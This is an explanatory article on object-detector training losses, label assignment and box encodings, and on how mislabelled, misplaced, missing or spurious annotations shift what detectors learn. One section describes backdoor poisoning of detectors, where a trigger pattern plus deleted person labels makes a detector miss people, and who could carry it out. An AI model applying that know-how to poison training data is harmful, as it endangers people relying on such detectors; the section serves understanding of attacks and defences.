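# How object-detection training objectives respond to corrupted bounding-box and class labels

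## What does a detector learn from, and how can its labels be wrong?

Object detection means finding every object of certain classes in an image and marking where each one is. A detector returns a list of objects, whereas an image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, such as "dog". Each item on the list has a class, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the coordinates of a bounding box, which is an upright rectangle drawn tightly around the object. Self-driving cars, surveillance systems and programs that look for tumours in medical images use detectors.

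An object detector is a neural network that learns from many images in which people or other programs have already marked the objects, rather than from hand-written rules. An algorithm adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the training objective, or loss, which measures how far the network's output is from those marks. The loss contains no information about the scene beyond the marks, so where a mark is wrong, training moves the detector's output towards the error.

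### From thousands of candidates to a few boxes

A detector starts with far more boxes than there are objects. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a design that became a standard reference for later work. It lays a grid over the image and places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each grid point, in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels gets a grid of about 60 by 40 points, or roughly 20,000 anchors. For each anchor, the network computes a score for the presence of an object and a correction to the box's position and size. Most anchors lie on background such as road, sky or wall and score low. Many neighbouring anchors around a real object score high, so without a further step the detector would report the same object many times.

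Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until it has kept or deleted every one. With Ren and colleagues' overlap limit of 0.7 (on a scale explained below), about 2,000 boxes per image remain. A second stage of the network sorts the best of these into classes and refines their coordinates, and a final round of suppression usually follows within each class. The user also sets a score threshold, such as 0.5, and the program discards boxes that score below it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed objects.

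Most convolutional detectors still use non-maximum suppression as a clean-up step, according to Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. Their own model does not use it, and neither do the transformer-based detectors of the DETR family. Training in these systems matches each object to a single prediction, so the network itself learns to give duplicates low scores.

### What an annotation is

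An annotation labels one object in one training image with a class and the four numbers that define a bounding box. The most common annotation format comes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs that Lin, Maire and colleagues presented in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). According to the documentation for the format converter Panlabel, COCO's four numbers are the x and y coordinates of the box's upper left corner, followed by its width and height, all in pixels.

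AWS's *The COCO dataset format*, a help page for Amazon's image-recognition service, includes a sample file with the box [399, 251, 155, 101] and category 0, which the file's key defines as "echo", a loudspeaker. The box starts 399 pixels from the left edge and 251 from the top of a 640-by-480-pixel photograph, and is 155 pixels wide and 101 high. Other sources store two opposite corners instead. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on detectors, uses this form, in which the same loudspeaker would be (echo, 399, 251, 554, 352). A program that reads one form as the other will misplace practically every box in the file.

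Crowd workers annotated COCO in stages, and each stage can introduce its own errors. Eight workers named the classes present in each image, and eight then marked every instance of those classes with a cross. A single worker traced the outline of each object, from which software can compute the box, and three to five others judged the tracing. Tracing took more than 22 hours per 1,000 objects. Where an image had more than about ten objects of one class, as in a crowd or a truckload of bananas, workers traced some of them and marked the rest as one region. Lin and colleagues also compared the workers with seven experts from among themselves, and found that even the experts often disagreed on whether a class was present in an image.

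### Measuring overlap and accuracy

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree. It is the area that they share, divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes each measure 100 by 100 pixels and the second is 20 pixels to the right of the first, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the second box is also 20 pixels lower, the shared area falls to 6,400, the combined area rises to 13,600, and the IoU drops to 0.47. A shift of one fifth of the box in each direction, which does not look like a large error, is therefore enough to bring the IoU below 0.5, the usual threshold for counting a predicted box as correct. Many studies add stricter thresholds. For example,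 *The Big Data Myth* (2023), which tests detectors trained on synthetic images, also reports results at 0.75.

Average precision (AP), which many papers write as mAP, condenses a detector's performance on a set of test images into one number. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolkit for analysing detection errors, describe the calculation. A prediction counts as a true positive if it has the same class as an annotated object and overlaps it by more than the IoU limit. Each object can have only one true positive, and any further prediction for it is a false positive. The evaluator then sorts all predictions of a class by score and, going down the list, computes two ratios at each score c:

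precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / N

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives with a score of at least c, and N is the number of annotated objects of the class. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve after replacing each precision value with the highest one at the same or greater recall.

Suppose there are two annotated dogs and three ranked predictions, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half, then 2/3 up to full recall, because the second dog is found only by the third prediction. The area under this curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83. The final score is the mean of this area over all classes. COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so a detector with loosely placed boxes scores lower even when it finds every object.

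AP depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if wrong labels lowered every score but kept the order. A user with a fixed score threshold, however, would get fewer detections. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) proposes a rival measure, criticizes AP for giving no guidance on where to set that threshold, and cites a system that used 0.8. AP also treats the annotations of the test images as correct, so detecting an object that the annotators missed counts as a false positive.

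### Four kinds of wrong label

*Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) sorts annotation errors into four kinds and illustrates each with a photograph from the apple category of OpenImages, a large public dataset. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) lists the same four.

The first photograph shows a cranberry labeled "apple". The box is in the right place, but the class is wrong.

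In the second photograph, the box cuts through the apple. A misplaced box like this has the right class but is shifted, too large or too small. Ryoo and colleagues suspect that misplaced boxes are the most common label error, because annotators disagree about where an object ends. But in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets and found that missing annotations were the most common error in all of them, and wrong classes the least common.

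An annotation is missing when a visible object has no label. For example, an annotator might box one apple in a picture of several and leave the others unlabeled. Missing annotations usually occur with small objects and in crowded scenes.

The last kind is the spurious box, an annotation where there is no object of any labelled class. In the photograph, it surrounds the Apple logo on a phone's packaging. Ryoo and colleagues also mention a traffic sign's truck symbol labelled "truck" and healthy tissue marked as a tumour. One image can contain several errors, and in the same photograph the phone's packaging is labelled "humidifier".

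The four kinds of error need different repairs. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) describes an automatic dataset-cleaning method that changes a wrong class but keeps the box, moves a misplaced box but keeps the class, adds a missing annotation, and deletes a spurious one. A reviewer can find the other three kinds by checking existing entries, but finding a missing annotation requires searching the whole image. This is why Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, call missing annotations the hardest kind of error to detect.

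The boundaries between these kinds of error are partly conventional. If a dataset has no class for cranberries, a cranberry labeled "apple" counts as a spurious box rather than a wrong class. Whether a logo counts as an apple depends on instructions that the annotators may never have received. A box that is far enough from its object no longer marks it, so the error is both a missing annotation and a spurious box. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) drew that line at zero overlap, counting an object as missing if no original box overlapped it and as misaligned if the IoU was above 0 but under 0.5.

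### Accident and intent

Label noise means unintended errors, which come from tired or hurried workers, vague instructions and, increasingly, machine-made labels. In label poisoning, someone changes annotations on purpose to alter what the trained detector does. You cannot tell from a single error which of the two it is, because a missing pedestrian label looks the same in the file whether a worker overlooked the pedestrian or an attacker deleted the label. The difference is that an attacker can choose which objects to mislabel and can tie that choice to something visible in the image.

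That tie makes a backdoor possible. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in training and that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the image. In the scheme of Chan and colleagues, the attacker pastes a small pattern into a fraction of the training images and edits their annotations, for instance by deleting the annotation for a person next to the pattern. The victim then trains the detector in the ordinary way. The detector should work as well as a clean one on ordinary images, so testing its AP on them would not reveal the backdoor, but it should fail to report a person who has the pattern beside them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also lists less conspicuous triggers, including faint changes spread over the pixels and natural features such as a pair of glasses. It also covers attacks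 that alter only the images and leave every label correct.

Three kinds of supplier could carry out this attack. Chan and colleagues assume a dataset publisher who posts a doctored copy of a clean dataset online and has no access to anyone's training. An annotation contractor has less control over the images but writes the labels, and could therefore use a trigger already in the pictures, such as a certain garment, without altering the images. Many users lack the data or computing power to train a detector from scratch, so they hire another firm to train one, or download a trained network and adapt it to their own images. Suppliers of trained models are in a stronger position than publishers or contractors because, as Abbasi and colleagues point out, they can tamper with the network's stored parameters directly. Even a thorough inspection of the labels would not reveal this tampering.

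### Many labels in one image, and the meaning of none

Much of what researchers know about wrong labels comes from image classification, where each image has one label, which is either right or wrong. By contrast, an image in the detection dataset COCO contains 7.7 annotated objects on average. *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026), a study of kidney-disease markers in microscope images, explains that work on noisy labels in detection therefore counts errors by the box rather than by the image. If 5% of annotations were wrong and the errors were independent, about a third of images with eight objects would contain at least one error (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). Discarding every affected image, which is workable in classification, would throw out mostly correct labels.

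Detectors also differ from classifiers in how missing labels affect them. An unlabelled image can be left out of a classifier's training set, so the classifier learns nothing from it. A detector, however, has to learn where objects are not, and it learns this from every part of the image that the annotators left blank. In Faster R-CNN, a candidate box becomes an example of background if it is not matched to an object and has an IoU below 0.3 with every annotated box. When an annotator misses an apple, the candidates that closely fit it can therefore be trained as background. An attacker who wants a detector to overlook certain objects can exploit the same rule just by deleting their annotations.

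Some datasets set aside areas that the annotators made no decision about. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, has "don't care" regions, and COCO's scoring ignores areas that annotators marked as crowds. Outside such areas, an object without a label counts as background.

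## How does the training objective combine classification and box regression?

A detector's training objective is the sum of two losses. The classification loss is large when the class scores differ from the annotated classes, and the box regression loss is large when the predicted boxes are far from the annotated ones. Computing either loss first requires pairing thousands of candidate boxes with the few annotated objects in the image. The rule for this pairing is called label assignment, and it accounts for much of the difference between families of detectors.

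### The general formula

In one training step, the network processes an image and outputs a box and a set of class scores for every candidate. The assignment rule compares the candidates with the annotations and makes some of them positive predictions, which have an annotated object as their target, and others negative predictions, which have background as their target. The program then computes the loss and how it would change with each of the network's parameters, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

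Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, write the loss as a sum of two terms and the assignment as a map π from predictions to objects. With the weights and divisors that individual detectors add, the loss for one image is:

L = (1/N_cls) · Σ(j in S) L_cls(p_j, c_π(j)) + (λ/N_box) · Σ(π(j) > 0) L_box(b̂_j, b_π(j))

- j numbers the candidates. p_j stands for the class scores of candidate j, and b̂_j for its predicted box.
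- π(j) is the number of the annotated object assigned to candidate j, or 0 for background.
- c_π(j) and b_π(j) are the class and box of that annotation. If π(j) is 0, the target class is background and there is no target box.
- S is the set of candidates that count towards the classification loss, which may be all of them or a sample.
- L_cls and L_box are the losses for a single candidate.
- N_cls and N_box are divisors that keep the sums at a similar size from image to image, and λ sets the weight of the box term.

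The box term applies only to positive predictions, because a patch of background has no correct box. Dunnett and colleagues note that using two terms is a simplification and that some detectors add a third.

Suppose an image contains one annotated dog and four candidates count toward the loss. One lies on the dog and has an object score of 0.6. The others lie on grass and have object scores of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With cross-entropy, explained below, their classification losses are 0.51, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.22, an average of 0.22. If the dog's candidate also has a box loss of 0.3, and λ and N_box are both 1, the total loss is 0.52. Without the dog's annotation, the same candidate would count as background, with a classification loss of 0.92 and no box loss.

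### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the annotated class u:

CE = −log p_u

The classification part of the objective is usually a cross-entropy loss, which is 0.11 when the detector gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01, and has no upper limit. With softmax, the probabilities of all classes, including one for background, add up to 1.

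Many one-stage detectors treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question instead. For a score p and a target y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, binary cross-entropy is:

BCE(p, y) = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

The classification loss of a candidate is the sum of its per-class losses. A positive prediction has a target of 1 for the annotated class and 0 for the rest, while a negative prediction has a target of 0 for every class.

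The slope of the loss, rather than its value, determines how far the parameters move. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) derives this slope with respect to the raw output from which the network computes the score. In the notation above, the slope is p − y. For a candidate with a dog score of 0.95 and a target of 0, the slope is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, so training pushes the raw output down strongly whether or not the target is correct.

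### Faster R-CNN: two stages and four terms

The detector of Ren and colleagues applies the combined loss twice. Its first stage, the region proposal network, only separates objects from background. An anchor is positive if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7. The anchor with the highest IoU for each annotated box is also positive, so an awkwardly shaped object still gets a positive anchor when none reaches 0.7. Other anchors are negative if their IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3, and the rest do not enter the loss.

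Negative anchors far outnumber positive ones. A typical image has roughly 20,000 anchors, but only the 6,000 or so that lie entirely inside it are used in training, and few of those match an object. If all of them counted, the loss would come mostly from background anchors. Ren and colleagues therefore sample 256 anchors at random from each image, at most half of them positive. If there are fewer than 128 positives, they fill the remaining places with negatives.

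Faster R-CNN sets N_cls to 256, the number of sampled anchors, and N_box to about 2,400, the number of grid points. It sets λ to 10, so the box term is multiplied by 10/2,400, or 1/240, which gives the two terms roughly equal weight. The paper's results changed little over a wide range of λ values.

The second stage, which classifies the proposals and refines their boxes, uses the loss that Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*, had designed for an earlier detector:

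L = −log p_u + λ · [u ≥ 1] · L_box

Here u is the target class, with 0 for background and object classes numbered from 1. The bracket equals 1 for an object and 0 for background, so negative predictions add no box loss. Girshick set λ to 1. The network outputs a separate set of four box corrections for every class, and only the set for the annotated class enters the loss.

The assignment thresholds also differ from those of the first stage. Girshick drew 64 proposals per image. A quarter were positives, with an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated box. The rest served as background, and their highest IoU with any annotated box was between 0.1 and 0.5. He suggests that the lower limit of 0.1 favours harder background examples, since these proposals overlap an object without fitting it. The limit also excludes any proposal that overlaps little or not at all with every annotated box, even if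 it lies on an unlabelled object.

For their main experiments, Ren and colleagues trained the two stages in alternation. They also describe joint training, in which the losses from both stages adjust the network's shared layers in the same step. Joint training gave similar accuracy and cut training time by 25 to 50%. Its objective has four terms: object or background, the proposal's box, the final class and the final box. The first term needs only the annotated coordinates, because it does not distinguish between object classes.

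### Dense detectors and focal loss

One-stage detectors have no proposal stage to filter out background, so they classify every candidate directly. RetinaNet (Lin et al.) has about 100,000 anchors per image. An anchor is positive if its IoU with an annotated box is at least 0.5 and negative if its highest IoU is below 0.4. Anchors between these thresholds do not contribute to the loss.

With so many negatives, the total classification loss from background can far exceed the loss from objects, even when the network already classifies the background well. For example, 100,000 background candidates with an object score of 0.01 each have a cross-entropy of about 0.01005 apiece, or 1,005 in total. Twenty positives with an object score of 0.1, which the network gets badly wrong, have a total cross-entropy of about 46.

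Lin and colleagues designed focal loss for this problem. They first define p_t as the probability that the network gives to the correct answer according to the annotation, so p_t is p for a target of 1 and 1 − p for a target of 0. Focal loss is then:

FL = −α_t · (1 − p_t)^γ · log p_t

The factor (1 − p_t)^γ shrinks the loss of candidates that the network already classifies well. With γ = 2, which worked best in the focal loss paper's tests, the loss is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy at p_t = 0.9, but at most four times smaller at p_t = 0.5 or below. In the example above, without α_t, the total background loss falls from 1,005 to 0.1, while the total loss for positives falls only from 46 to 37. The weight α_t balances positives against negatives. The best setting for γ = 2 was 0.25 for positives and 0.75 for negatives, because focal loss had already reduced the background loss so much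 that positives no longer needed extra weight.

Focal loss improved considerably on cross-entropy at the time. RetinaNet's first training run with ordinary cross-entropy diverged. Training became stable when Lin and colleagues set the network's initial object scores to about 0.01, and the network then reached an AP of 30.2 on COCO. Weighting positive and negative examples differently raised this to 31.1, and focal loss with the same network raised it to 34.0. With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of another method that trains only on the candidates with the highest loss.

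Focal loss has a drawback if labels may be wrong. A robust loss reduces the influence of candidates with large errors, in case they are outliers, and Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite. By their formula, before the weight α_t is applied, the slope of focal loss at p_t = 0.9 is about 0.003, against 0.1 for cross-entropy. At p_t = 0.1, where the network and the annotation disagree strongly, it is 1.1 against 0.9. Focal loss thus concentrates training on such disagreements, which wrong labels can cause.

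### Assignment by position

*FCOS* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2019) uses no anchors. Its candidates are points on a grid over the image, and a point is positive if it falls inside an annotated box. A positive point has the box's class as its classification target and the distances to the box's four sides as its regression targets. A box of 160 by 160 pixels covers about 100 points of a grid with 16-pixel spacing, so one annotation can produce many positive points. If a point falls inside several boxes, the smallest one is its target. To reduce these conflicts, FCOS uses five grids of different spacing and assigns each a range of object sizes, which reduced the share of ambiguous points from 23% to 7%.

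The classification loss is focal loss, and the box loss depends on the IoU between the predicted and annotated boxes. *Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Sparsely Annotated Dataset* (2020) writes the two terms with equal weight:

L = (1/N) · Σ L_cls + (1/N) · Σ [c > 0] · L_box

Both sums run over all grid points, N is the number of positive ones, and c is the target class, with 0 for background. FCOS adds a third term for "centre-ness", a score between 0 and 1 that is highest in the middle of the box. FCOS trains this score with binary cross-entropy against a target computed from the annotated box. Points near the edge of an object tend to predict poor boxes, so the detector multiplies their class scores by their centre-ness to rank them lower. A later version, which counts only points in the central part of each box as positive, scored higher, with an AP of 38.1 against 37.4.

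### Assignment by the network's own predictions

RetinaNet, FCOS and the first stage of Faster R-CNN choose positives by comparing the annotations with fixed anchors or points, so the same image always yields the same positives. In the second stage of Faster R-CNN, the candidates are proposals that change as the first stage learns, but the rule considers only their overlap with the annotated boxes. In *TOOD* (2021), the choice depends on the network's current class scores as well as on its predicted boxes. For each annotated object, the program gives every candidate a value:

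t = s^α · u^β

Here s is the candidate's score for the object's class, u is the IoU between its predicted box and the annotated one, and the exponents α and β are 1 and 6 (this α is unrelated to the weight in focal loss). The 13 candidates with the highest t become positive, and the rest become negative. The large exponent on u strongly favours well-placed boxes. A candidate with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.6 has a t of 0.04, while one with a score of 0.3 and an IoU of 0.9 has a t of 0.16.

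The target score for a positive prediction is also proportional to t, rather than fixed at 1. It is scaled so that the highest target for each object equals the highest IoU among its candidates. If the two candidates above were the only ones, the better-placed one would have a target of 0.9 and the other 0.24. The target also weights the box loss, so poorly aligned predictions have less influence on both terms.

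This method, called task-aligned assignment, reached an AP of 40.3 on COCO. With the same basic network and training time, selection by IoU thresholds reached 36.5, and selection by the central part of the box reached 37.3. Part of the gain may come from the new targets and weights, which changed together with the selection rule.

The YOLO family of fast one-stage detectors has used several versions of the objective. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching* (Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) gives the YOLOv5 loss as a weighted sum of box, class and objectness terms. Objectness is a separate score for whether a candidate contains any object. YOLOv5 dates from 2020 but remains common in research on wrong labels. Bhaskar and colleagues trained it on machine-made annotations, and Dunnett and colleagues tested their defence on YOLOv5, FCOS and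 the transformer-based detector DINO in 2026.

### DETR: one prediction per object

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, replaced the thresholds with a search for the best overall pairing of predictions with annotated objects. Their detector, DETR, always outputs 100 predictions per image, far more than the number of objects in a typical image. Training matches each annotated object to exactly one prediction, and the remaining predictions have "no object" as their target.

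The program first computes a cost for every possible pair of annotation i and prediction j:

cost(i, j) = −p_j(c_i) + 5 · L1(b_i, b̂_j) + 2 · L_GIoU(b_i, b̂_j)

The first term is low when prediction j gives the annotated class a high probability. L1 is the sum of the absolute differences between the two boxes' coordinates, which DETR expresses as fractions of the image size. L_GIoU is a loss based on generalised IoU, which extends IoU to distinguish nearby boxes from distant ones when they do not overlap. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method from 1955, then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.

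The lowest total does not always give each object its cheapest prediction. Suppose an image contains a dog and a cat, and the costs for three predictions are as follows:

| Annotation | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Cat | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The algorithm matches the dog to prediction 2 and the cat to prediction 1, for a total of 0.7, and prediction 3 becomes background. If the dog were matched to prediction 1, the cat would have to be matched to prediction 2, for a total of 1.7. Without the cat's annotation, the dog would be matched to prediction 1 and prediction 2 would become background. A missing annotation can therefore change the targets of predictions for a different object.

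Once it has the pairs, the program computes the loss. Each matched pair contributes the cross-entropy of the annotated class plus the same box terms, with the same weights of 5 and 2. Each unmatched prediction contributes only a cross-entropy for "no object", which Carion and colleagues divide by 10. In an image with seven objects, the 93 background terms then weigh about as much as nine class terms from matched pairs. The matching cost uses the class probability rather than its logarithm, which puts the class term on a scale similar to that of the box terms and gave better results.

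DETR refines its predictions in a series of layers, and training repeats the matching and the loss after each one. *Understanding differences in applying DETR to natural and medical images* (2024) describes the same procedure with focal loss as the class term. According to *Hausdorff Distance Matching with Adaptive Query Denoising for Rotated Detection Transformer* (2023), later models such as Deformable DETR, DN-DETR, DAB-DETR and DINO use focal loss, L1 distance and generalised IoU for both matching and training. Using the same measures for both keeps the matching consistent with the loss that the network minimises.

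### Weights and divisors

Detectors often divide a loss by the number of positives or objects. RetinaNet divides the classification loss of about 100,000 anchors by the number of positive ones, because most of the negatives contribute almost nothing under focal loss. DETR divides by the number of annotated objects in the batch, the group of images processed in one step. Tian and colleagues warn in the notes to their FCOS code that dividing by the number of positives can make training unstable when that number is small or varies a lot, and they recommend a different setting for such data.

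These divisors also make each candidate's weight depend on how complete the annotations are. If annotators left out half of the objects in an image, and each labeled object kept the same number of positives, RetinaNet's divisor would halve. Every candidate in the classification loss, including all of the background, would then count twice as much.

The weight of a single object also depends on how many candidates contribute to the loss. Dunnett and colleagues had this problem when they tried to repair backdoored detectors. Most candidates were unrelated to the object whose class they wanted to restore, which diluted the correction from the ordinary loss. They added a separate loss for the predictions matched to that object, of which there is usually one in DETR-type detectors and may be several in dense detectors.

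### Two uses of one annotation

All of these detectors use each annotation twice in a training step. The assignment rule uses it to choose the positive predictions, and the loss then uses it as the target for those predictions. The loss is computed with the assignment already fixed, so it cannot correct a bad choice.

In Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS, only the annotated coordinates affect which predictions are positive, so a wrong class label gives those predictions the wrong class target but does not change which ones are selected. In TOOD and DETR, the selection also depends on the predicted score for the annotated class, so a wrong class label can change which predictions are positive. This effect is limited in TOOD because its selection metric gives the IoU a much larger exponent than the score.

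A misplaced box can affect both steps in any of these detectors. Suppose a 100 by 100 pixel object is annotated 20 pixels too far right and 20 pixels too low, and a candidate box fits the real object exactly. The candidate's IoU with the annotation is 0.47. RetinaNet leaves it out of the loss because 0.47 lies between its two thresholds. The first stage of Faster R-CNN also leaves it out, unless no other anchor fits the annotation better. If it reaches the second stage as a proposal, Girshick's thresholds label it as background. In FCOS, the point at the object's centre is still inside the annotated box and stays positive, but training moves the box predicted there towards the misplaced annotation. DETR has no minimum overlap, so it can still match the candidate to the annotation, and the box loss then pulls the candidate away from the object.

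## How do the encodings of class and coordinates shape the loss?

Before computing the loss, the training program encodes the annotated class and coordinates, for example by converting the class to a list of zeros and ones and the box to offsets from an anchor. The choice of encoding affects how large the loss is for a given error in the label.

When an annotated box is shifted by a given number of pixels, most losses penalise a correct prediction more if the object is small. Suppose a detector predicts the boxes of two objects perfectly, but both annotations are 10 pixels too far to the right. For an object of 100 by 100 pixels, the annotation and the predicted box share 9,000 of the 11,000 pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.82. For an object of 20 by 20 pixels, they share 200 of 600, so their IoU is 0.33.

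### Class targets of 0 and 1

The simplest encoding of a class is a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the annotated class and a 0 for every other. Girshick added a position for background, so a dataset with 80 classes has vectors of 81 numbers. Since softmax scores add up to 1, a higher score for one class means lower scores for the others. This encoding assumes that each candidate shows exactly one of the listed classes or background, and that the annotator knows which.

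Detectors that treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question have no output for background. They use a sigmoid function to turn each class output into a score between 0 and 1. A candidate can score high for both "car" and "vehicle", so the encoding allows an object to have two correct names. But an annotation with a single class sets the target for every other class to 0, so the detector learns to report both names only if the annotators supply both.

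A wrong class label has a similar effect on training with softmax or sigmoid outputs. Suppose an annotator labelled a dog "cat", and the network's scores for a candidate on that dog are 0.95 for dog, 0.03 for cat and, with softmax, 0.02 for background. The softmax loss is −log 0.03 = 3.5. The sigmoid loss is 6.5, because it also includes −log(1 − 0.95) = 3.0 for the dog score. But both losses have a slope of 0.95 with respect to the raw dog output and −0.97 with respect to the raw cat output, so training lowers the first and raises the second about equally strongly in both cases. If the dog had no annotation at all, training would lower the dog output under either encoding and, with softmax, also raise the background output, which a sigmoid detector doesn't have.

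### Class targets scaled by IoU

A detector that ranks its boxes by class score alone may keep a badly placed box and suppress a better one. FCOS reduces this problem with a separate centre-ness score, and other detectors predict an IoU for each box. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Generalized Focal Loss* that only positive predictions train these extra scores, so their values on background are arbitrary. They found background patches with a predicted IoU above 0.9.

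Their solution was to put the IoU into the class target. For a positive prediction, the target y for the annotated class is the IoU between the predicted and annotated boxes instead of 1. For background it is 0. Quality focal loss extends focal loss to these fractional targets. With s as the predicted score, it is:

QFL(s) = −|y − s|^β · [(1 − y) · log(1 − s) + y · log s]

The bracket is binary cross-entropy with a fractional target. The factor in front shrinks the loss as the score approaches the target, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0 at s = y. In Li and colleagues' tests on COCO, β = 2 worked best, with an AP of 39.9. Setting β = 0, which removes the factor, gave 37.6. The same detector scored 39.2 with centre-ness and 39.6 with a separate IoU score.

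With a target of this kind, an error in the annotated box also makes the class target wrong. If the detector places its box perfectly but the annotation is 10 pixels off, the target score is 0.82 for the large object and 0.33 for the small one. At a predicted score of 0.9, quality focal loss is 0.003 for the large object and 0.50 for the small one. Training therefore lowers the detector's confidence in a small object that it has classified and located correctly.

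Varifocal loss, a related design from 2020, uses the same IoU target but a different weighting:

VFL(s) = −y · [y · log s + (1 − y) · log(1 − s)] for positive predictions

VFL(s) = −α · s^γ · log(1 − s) for background

This loss weights each positive prediction by its target, so a prediction that overlaps its annotation poorly has less influence. The weighting reduces the difference in slope between the two objects. At a score of 0.9, the slope with respect to the raw output is 0.07 for the large object and 0.19 for the small one, compared with 0.008 and 0.34 for quality focal loss. Poor overlap lowers the weight whether the prediction or the annotation is wrong, because the IoU does not distinguish the two cases.

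### Four numbers for a box

Faster R-CNN encodes a box by its difference from an anchor. With x and y for the centre of a box, w and h for its width and height, and the subscript a for the anchor, Ren and colleagues use:

- t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a
- t_y = (y − y_a) / h_a
- t_w = log(w / w_a)
- t_h = log(h / h_a)

The program applies these formulas to both the predicted and the annotated box, and the loss compares the results. Dividing by the anchor's size converts pixels to fractions of that size. If each anchor is the same size as its object, the 10-pixel error becomes 0.1 for the large object and 0.5 for the small one. With a 128-pixel anchor, the small object's error would be 0.08, so the encoded error also depends on which anchor sizes are available.

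Because of the logarithm, the effect of a size error depends on how large it is relative to the object. An annotation that is 10 pixels too wide changes t_w by 0.10 for the large object and 0.41 for the small one. An annotation that is 10 pixels too narrow changes it by 0.11 for the large object and 0.69 for the small one. A box that is too tight causes a bigger error than one that is too loose by the same number of pixels, particularly for small objects.

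FCOS measures the distances to the four sides from a grid point (x, y) inside the annotated box, whose corners are (x_0, y_0) and (x_1, y_1):

l = x − x_0, t = y − y_0, r = x_1 − x, b = y_1 − y

If an annotated box is 10 pixels too far right, the distance to its left edge, l, is 10 pixels too small and the distance to its right edge, r, is 10 pixels too large, whatever the object's size. *Object discovery and representation networks* (2022) divides these distances by the grid spacing. On a grid with 8-pixel spacing, the error is then 1.25 units on each side, again regardless of object size.

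DETR encodes the centre and size of a box as fractions of the image:

(x / W, y / H, w / W, h / H)

W and H are the width and height of the image. In an image 640 pixels wide, the 10-pixel error is 0.016 for both objects. If the same object is photographed from twice as far away and its annotation errors shrink with it, both take up a smaller fraction of the image. The absolute differences between these coordinates therefore give large boxes more weight for the same relative error. Carion and colleagues combined the absolute differences with a loss based on generalised IoU to reduce this imbalance.

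### A distribution for each side

All of these encodings represent the position of a side by a single number, even if shadow, blur or another object hides where the side is. Li and colleagues replaced each number with a set of probabilities. They divide the possible distances from a grid point to a side into steps, numbered from 0 to n and usually one grid spacing apart. The network gives each step i a probability S_i through softmax, and the predicted distance is the average of the steps, weighted by these probabilities:

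ŷ = Σ i · S_i

Many different distributions have the same average. Distribution focal loss (DFL) favours those that are concentrated around the annotated distance y. If i and i + 1 are the steps on either side of y, it is:

DFL = −[(i + 1 − y) · log S_i + (y − i) · log S_(i+1)]

For example, if the annotated left side is 45 pixels from a point on a grid with 8-pixel spacing, y is 45/8 = 5.625. The loss is lowest when step 5 has a probability of 0.375 and step 6 has 0.625, which gives an average of 5.625.

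A distribution can also represent disagreement between annotators. Suppose 70% of annotations for objects that look alike put the side at step 5 and 30% put it at step 7. Training with DFL alone would give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, with an average of 5.6. Training a model to predict a single number using the absolute difference as the loss would give the median, 5, with no sign that some annotators chose 7. However, a wide distribution does not identify the correct position. If every annotation is off in the same direction, the distribution will be narrow and wrong.

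In Li and colleagues' tests, DFL improved accuracy slightly, raising the AP of FCOS from 38.5 to 39.0 and that of another detector from 39.2 to 39.5. Predicting a distribution without DFL gave FCOS an AP of 38.8, which accounts for more than half of its gain. Their full objective also includes a generalised IoU loss, computed from the average position.

Detectors from 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they use this encoding. According to Jocher and colleagues, the YOLO versions from YOLOv8 to YOLO11 use DFL, and D-FINE, a DETR-type detector presented in 2025, has even more steps per side. Their YOLO26 returned to direct regression with an L1 loss, partly because 16 steps for each of four sides require 64 outputs per grid point instead of 4. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the design, adds that the softmax is hard to convert to the low-precision arithmetic of specialised chips and often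 slows them down.

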